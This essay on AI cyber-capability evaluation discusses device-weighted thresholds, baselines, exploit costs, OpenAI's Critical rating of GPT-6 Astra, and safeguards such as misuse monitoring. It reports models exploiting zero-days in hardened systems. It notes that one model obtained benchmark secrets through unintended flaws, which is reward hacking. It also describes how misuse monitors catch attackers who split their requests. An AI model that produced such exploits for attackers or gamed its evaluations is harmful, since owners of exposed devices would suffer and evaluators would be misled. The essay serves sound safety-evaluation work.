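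The method assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of devices, but each hijacked camera does more harm as part of a large group. The method also becomes unwieldy with ten strata, when the assessor has to judge nine ratios. In that case the assessor can publish a few scores for readers with different concerns. The IMF considers it unlikely that one price index can serve every purpose equally well, and it recommends defining and naming each variant and stating which one is the headline figure. For example, an index for adjusting pensions can use the spending of pensioners alone. Similarly, a hospital regulator could have a score that uses the same test results as the national one but weights them by the equipment in hospitals.

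There is still a case for a headline figure. If the assessor publishes only a table of strata, readers who need one number will probably add up the successes, and the weights will then depend on how many targets the tester built for each stratum. But an average is unsuitable when a single success in one stratum would be intolerable, so the assessor should then report that stratum's success rate and number of attempts beside the headline figure.

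## Setting capability thresholds with deployment data

Once a developer has a success rate for each stratum, it has to decide which results should make it add safeguards or restrict the model. Deployment data can help it choose which strata get a limit and how to weight the strata in a combined score. The developer can also use the data to set a limit as a number of reachable devices instead of a percentage of test tasks.

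The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which set a limit on the likelihood or severity of harm. It considers risk thresholds more direct but hard to apply reliably. Adding deployment data brings a capability threshold somewhat closer to a risk threshold, but also makes it depend on uncertain device counts.

### Three designs and one awkward model

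A developer could set a single limit on the weighted score or a separate limit for each stratum. It could also keep a limit on hardened targets, as OpenAI's Critical level does, and add a second limit, an exposure trigger, on the number of reachable systems the model puts at risk.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test of these designs. In the ExploitGym results of Wang and colleagues, it exploited 12 of the 520 flaws in ordinary programs with protections off, and none of those 12 with protections on. The limits in the table are invented. The weighted score assumes that 70% of systems are protected, as in the earlier example, and the exposure trigger uses the 300,000 reachable home routers from the reporting template.

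| Design | Limit | Result for Opus 4.6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened targets only | 1% | 0% | Passes |
| One weighted score | 2% | 0.7% | Passes |
| A limit for each stratum | 1% protected, 2% unprotected | 0% and 2.3% | Crosses the unprotected limit |
| Hardened limit plus exposure trigger | 1%, and 20,000 routers | 0%, and 6,900 to 62,000 routers | Depends on the flaws per router |

The range in the last row comes from the number of flaws per device. If each router has one flaw within the attacker's reach, the model could exploit 2.3% of the routers. If each has ten and the model's chances of exploiting each flaw are independent, it could exploit 21%, which is probably too high for the reasons given earlier. The weighted score also changes with the mix of systems. Weights from embedded Linux firmware would make it 2.0% to 2.3%, enough to cross the limit.

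The model's rate on unprotected programs is also based on only twelve successes. Its 95% range is 1.3% to 4.0%, so a retest could put it on either side of a 2% limit. However, Opus 4.6 obtained the secret value in 21 further tasks across the whole benchmark through a flaw other than the intended one, and counting these would raise its exposure figure.

A single weighted score is easy to publish and compare, but a high success rate in one stratum can offset a low one in another. With the same 70:30 weights, a model that exploits 30% of unprotected systems and no protected ones scores 9%. So does a model that exploits 2% of unprotected systems and 12% of protected ones, although only the second threatens organisations whose systems are protected. A single score also hides changes in small strata, as it did with the water-plant controllers.

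Separate limits for each stratum would catch those changes, but they also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of six strata has 30 targets, and the developer acts if the model succeeds on four or more in any stratum. A model with a true success rate of 5% everywhere has a 6% chance of reaching four in a given stratum and a 31% chance of doing so in at least one. Requiring the model to reach four again on 30 new targets from the same stratum cuts the 31% to about 2%. Separate limits can also miss a broad ability that stays just below all of them. If the limit is 10% in each stratum, a model that can exploit 9% of the devices in every stratum would cross no limit, but it would endanger 90,000 of a million reachable devices.

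The exposure trigger would catch that model because it adds up devices across strata. However, it relies on uncertain device counts. The template's plausible range for home routers is 150,000 to 600,000, so the estimated number at risk also varies by a factor of four. The trigger also gives little weight to classes with few devices, such as water-plant controllers.

The last design is probably the best of the three if the developer adds separate limits for the few strata where a single success would be intolerable. It assesses the model's maximum capability separately from exposure, which matters because the two call for different safeguards.

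### The objection that every model would cross the limit

Many legacy systems are so easy to break into that a threshold based on them may not distinguish between models. In the earlier example of 1,000 reachable controllers, 600 have no login or still use the factory password. A short script with a list of passwords and commands would take over those 600 and cross any threshold below 60%. So would any model able to run the script, including models that have been public for years.

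A threshold that every model crosses doesn't help a developer decide when to act. Acting on it anyway does harm, because safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its standard safeguards, completes 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. For vetted defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue access programme, it completes 92%. If developers put the standard restrictions on every model that can break into an old router, unvetted defenders would lose much of this help while attackers carried on with free tools.

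The objection is correct about raw success rates, so the tester should subtract a baseline. To measure it, an operator attacks each target with existing tools, such as public exploits, scanners and password lists. An operator of the same skill then attacks it with those tools plus the model, under the same time limit and with the same starting information. The second operator should be a different person, or half the operators should start with the model, because anyone who has already spent a day on a router will do better the next time.

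Here is an invented example for three strata:

| Stratum | Reachable systems | Existing tools | Tools plus model | Systems added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home routers with few protections | 300,000 | 50% | 60% | 30,000 |
| Unsupported firewalls and VPN gateways | 50,000 | 10% | 50% | 20,000 |
| Controllers with no login or a factory password | 600 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Without the baseline, the model appears to endanger about 205,600 systems, nearly nine tenths of them home routers. Applying the baseline reduces the total to 50,000, 40% of them firewalls. It also removes the controllers from the count, although their owners should still worry about them.

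The date of the baseline also matters. OpenAI's "net new" condition gives 2021 as an example date for the existing tools, whereas Amazon's threshold compares a model with whatever research or tools are publicly available. With a moving baseline like Amazon's, ten releases that each add four percentage points would all stay under a five-point limit, yet together they add 40 points. A fixed baseline reveals the 40-point gain, but eventually every new model exceeds the limit, even if it adds nothing to models that anyone can download. Publishing both figures takes little extra work, since both comparisons use the same runs with the model.

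The baseline is expensive because it needs human operators. Giving an operator eight hours on each of 180 targets, at $100 an hour, would cost $144,000, several times the computing bill estimated earlier for a suite of that size. A tester could reduce this by running the baseline on a random third of the targets and accepting a wider margin of error. Comparing a new model with an older one is cheaper, and the Forum suggests benchmarking against a reference model to see whether a new one is a material change. ExploitGym allows that comparison, but it did not test people or conventional tools on the same tasks, so it can't show what any of the models adds to either.

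### Cost, speed and number of targets

Even with a baseline, success rates can fail to show that a model makes existing attacks much cheaper. The cost has to include failed attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that the model found in a run costing under $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the full search of about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. That search also produced several dozen other findings.

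The same correction reverses a comparison in ExploitGym. The last column below is the cost of attempting all 898 tasks with protections off, divided by the number of successes.

| Model | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8.08 | about $1,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $8.64 | about $440 |
| GPT-5.4 | $12.20 | about $420 |
| GPT-5.5 | $22.99 | about $260 |

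When failed runs are included, Opus 4.6 costs five times as much per exploit as GPT-5.5, although it looks like the cheapest model if only successful runs are counted. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 but cost a third as much per success, because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. With $10,000, an attacker under the benchmark's conditions could expect about 38 working exploits from GPT-5.5 and about eight from Opus 4.6.

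Speed matters most for systems that will eventually receive a patch. GPT-5.5's successful runs took 50 minutes on average, while the median organisation in Verizon's data takes 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers are using. On an unsupported camera, a flaw stays unpatched for years, so cost and the number of products an attacker can cover matter more than speed.

A threshold could combine these measures. For example, a developer might act when a model lets an operator with basic skills exploit 50 products that have no public exploit, within a week and for less than $10,000. A tester could check each of these invented figures, whereas a threshold of "significant uplift" would leave the tester to decide what counts.

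### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has a hardened-target limit and no exposure trigger, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross the framework's Critical level. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It cited expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, but named no targets. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and published most of the detail in the system card two days later.

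| Target | Result for Astra |
|---|---|
| 41 older flaws in V8 (ExploitBench) | 100%, possibly inflated by recall |
| 20 V8 flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | Well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol; Astra also found and used two zero-days |
| One widely used browser | Working exploit chain after 29 hours, on a build that lacked some protections; 12 hours later, on the official release |
| One operating-system kernel in a hardened configuration | From ordinary user to full control of the machine within 12 hours |
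| 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 solved, against one for GPT-5.6 Sol |

In the browser and kernel tests, OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas or directions. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts did intervene once in the browser test, when they noticed the missing protections and asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release.

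OpenAI does not state how many systems count as "many" in the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems", or what makes a system critical. In its paraphrase, OpenAI omits "critical" and writes that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. It used nearly the same sentence at launch in its *Safety overview* (2026). The paraphrase follows the framework's condition about zero-day exploits rather than the alternative condition about new attack strategies.

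One browser, one kernel and one JavaScript engine are a small sample if "many" refers to products. If it refers to machines, one widely used browser accounts for a very large number, including computers in hospitals and banks. OpenAI may have reasoned this way. If so, the size of the installed base already influenced the decision without anyone estimating it. The framework justifies the Critical level by the danger of someone "hacking military or industrial systems", and OpenAI also lists disruption of industrial control systems among its catastrophe scenarios. However, OpenAI does not name an industrial controller as the target in any of the exploit tests it published.

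The browser result is strong evidence about the capability ceiling, since Astra went from a general instruction to an exploit for the official release in 41 hours. It provides almost no information about exposure on older systems.

Outside evaluators confirmed part of the judgement. Irregular found that Astra could exploit zero-days in real products, including a memory-corruption flaw in several release lines of an open-source database, up to the latest. It concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the browser exploit in its tests worked with the content sandbox switched off. Irregular tested without public internet access and may define "fully hardened" differently from OpenAI, so its results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. Astra's later success on the UK AISI's Zero Energy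 network supports the part of the judgement about whole attacks on hardened targets, though there are doubts about how hardened that network was.

GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, is closer to the Opus 4.6 case. It exploited 22.1% of the flaws in ExploitGym but only 5.5% of the recent V8 flaws, and it solved only one of the 22 challenges based on internal software. OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical, partly because it showed no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. That rating is reasonable if the threshold concerns hardened zero-days. An exposure trigger would also have raised the question of how many old devices a cheaper model with these success rates endangers.

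OpenAI's next Critical rating, for the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber, also relied on findings in browsers and kernels. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI used the model to find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

No developer or institute appears to have published a threshold that uses counts of deployed systems or adoption rates of mitigations. OpenAI's published evidence on Astra contains no such counts, although its internal safeguards report may. The closest is the Forum's advice to draw on Mandiant's incident reports when modelling threats, which helps developers choose attack techniques but does not supply weights. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, so its wording may change (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety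 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

### Matching the safeguards to the systems

The Critical level requires safeguards against misuse of zero-days in hardened systems, and one of the most useful is giving defenders time to patch. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, also included open-source developers and was meant to provide that time. This protects systems that receive updates, but slowly. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, partly because people check the most severe reports before Anthropic sends them out. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details. If a maintainer needs all 135 days and a typical organisation then takes Verizon's median of 43 days to install the patch, the flaw stays open for nearly six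 months after the report.

Early patches don't help systems that cannot be updated, and may harm them, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw dating from 2010 in the video software FFmpeg, though Anthropic thinks it would be hard to exploit. If a camera maker copied FFmpeg into its firmware in 2015 and has since closed, its cameras will never get the fix. The patch that protects laptops would then turn a zero-day in those cameras into an N-day.

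| Systems | What reduces exposure | How long it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers, phones and supported servers | Patches before the model's wide release | Months |
| Servers with overdue patches | Warnings to owners and pressure to update | Months, often longer |
| Unsupported firewalls and industrial controllers | Isolation or replacement by the owner | Until the device is gone |
| Unsupported home routers and cameras | Filtering by internet providers, access limits and misuse monitoring | Years |

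A model developer directly controls who may use the model for exploit work and what activity to monitor for. It can't put device owners' controllers behind a firewall, but it can tell agencies such as CISA and the NCSC, ideally before launch, which classes of device the model exploits most easily, so that they can warn owners.

Access limits for legacy exploits would have to last much longer than limits meant to give defenders time to patch. A camera that loses support after three years but stays in use for eight can't be patched for the last five. Holding back a whole model for that long is unrealistic, but a developer can keep restricting one kind of request, such as exploits for unsupported products, to vetted users. OpenAI already does something similar with chained exploits and large-scale vulnerability research. These limits only work until anyone can download a comparable model. After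 that, the main defences left are isolating the devices or replacing them.

Monitoring also needs different signals. OpenAI's account of malicious use concentrates on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and on whole attacks against hardened targets. Someone asking for help with a published flaw in a ten-year-old router may look like a student or a hobbyist. The suspicious pattern is one customer, perhaps with several accounts, working through dozens of router models or asking for a tool that runs the same exploit against many addresses. OpenAI says it assesses risk across whole operations and campaigns because users can split harmful work into harmless-looking pieces, so its existing approach could cover this pattern. The monitors would still need rules for old products, and they would sometimes stop legitimate researchers, who study old routers for the same reasons that attackers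 do.

### When to revise the weights

Owners replace and patch systems all the time, so an assessor needs rules for when a change justifies new weights. The Forum advises companies to update their threat models continuously as new incident reports and research appear. For weights, it is more practical to keep the yearly update suggested earlier and allow a few defined exceptions, because constant small changes would make models hard to compare. The calculations below use the reporting template, which covers a million reachable systems.

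Vendors announce the end of support in advance, so the assessor can schedule a revision. The risk grows gradually after the end date, as people discover flaws that the vendor won't fix. Suppose 60,000 of the template's 400,000 current servers lose support but stay in use. If the model's success rate on them climbs from 10% to the 40% it achieves on servers with overdue patches, another 18,000 systems are at risk. The assessor should move all 60,000 servers to their own stratum on the end date and retest them as new flaws accumulate. Servers with a paid support extension can stay in their existing stratum.

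The assessor should account for a new widespread flaw before the yearly revision. If half of the 300,000 home routers share a newly disclosed flaw, and the model exploits 90% of those instead of 60%, the number at risk rises by 45,000. The assessor should split the stratum into affected and unaffected routers and rerun the baseline, because a public exploit may appear within days. Once it does, attackers can break into the routers without a model, so the exposure is higher but the uplift may be close to zero. The assessor can remove the temporary stratum once most owners have patched, which may never happen for unsupported routers.

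Protections usually spread slowly. If routers last eight years, owners replace about 37,500 of the 300,000 each year. Even if every new router had full protections and the model succeeded against only 10% of them, the number at risk would fall by just 18,750, or about two percentage points of the score. Yearly revisions are enough to track changes this slow, and they should use measurements of firmware, not vendors' announcements. Browsers are the exception, because an automatic update can switch on a protection for most users within weeks.

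Developers have a reason to revise the weights just before a difficult launch if the change would lower a model's score. The assessor should therefore fix the weights before testing a model. If a model crosses the limit under the old weights but stays below it under the new ones, someone outside the company should check the new deployment counts before the developer relaxes any safeguard.
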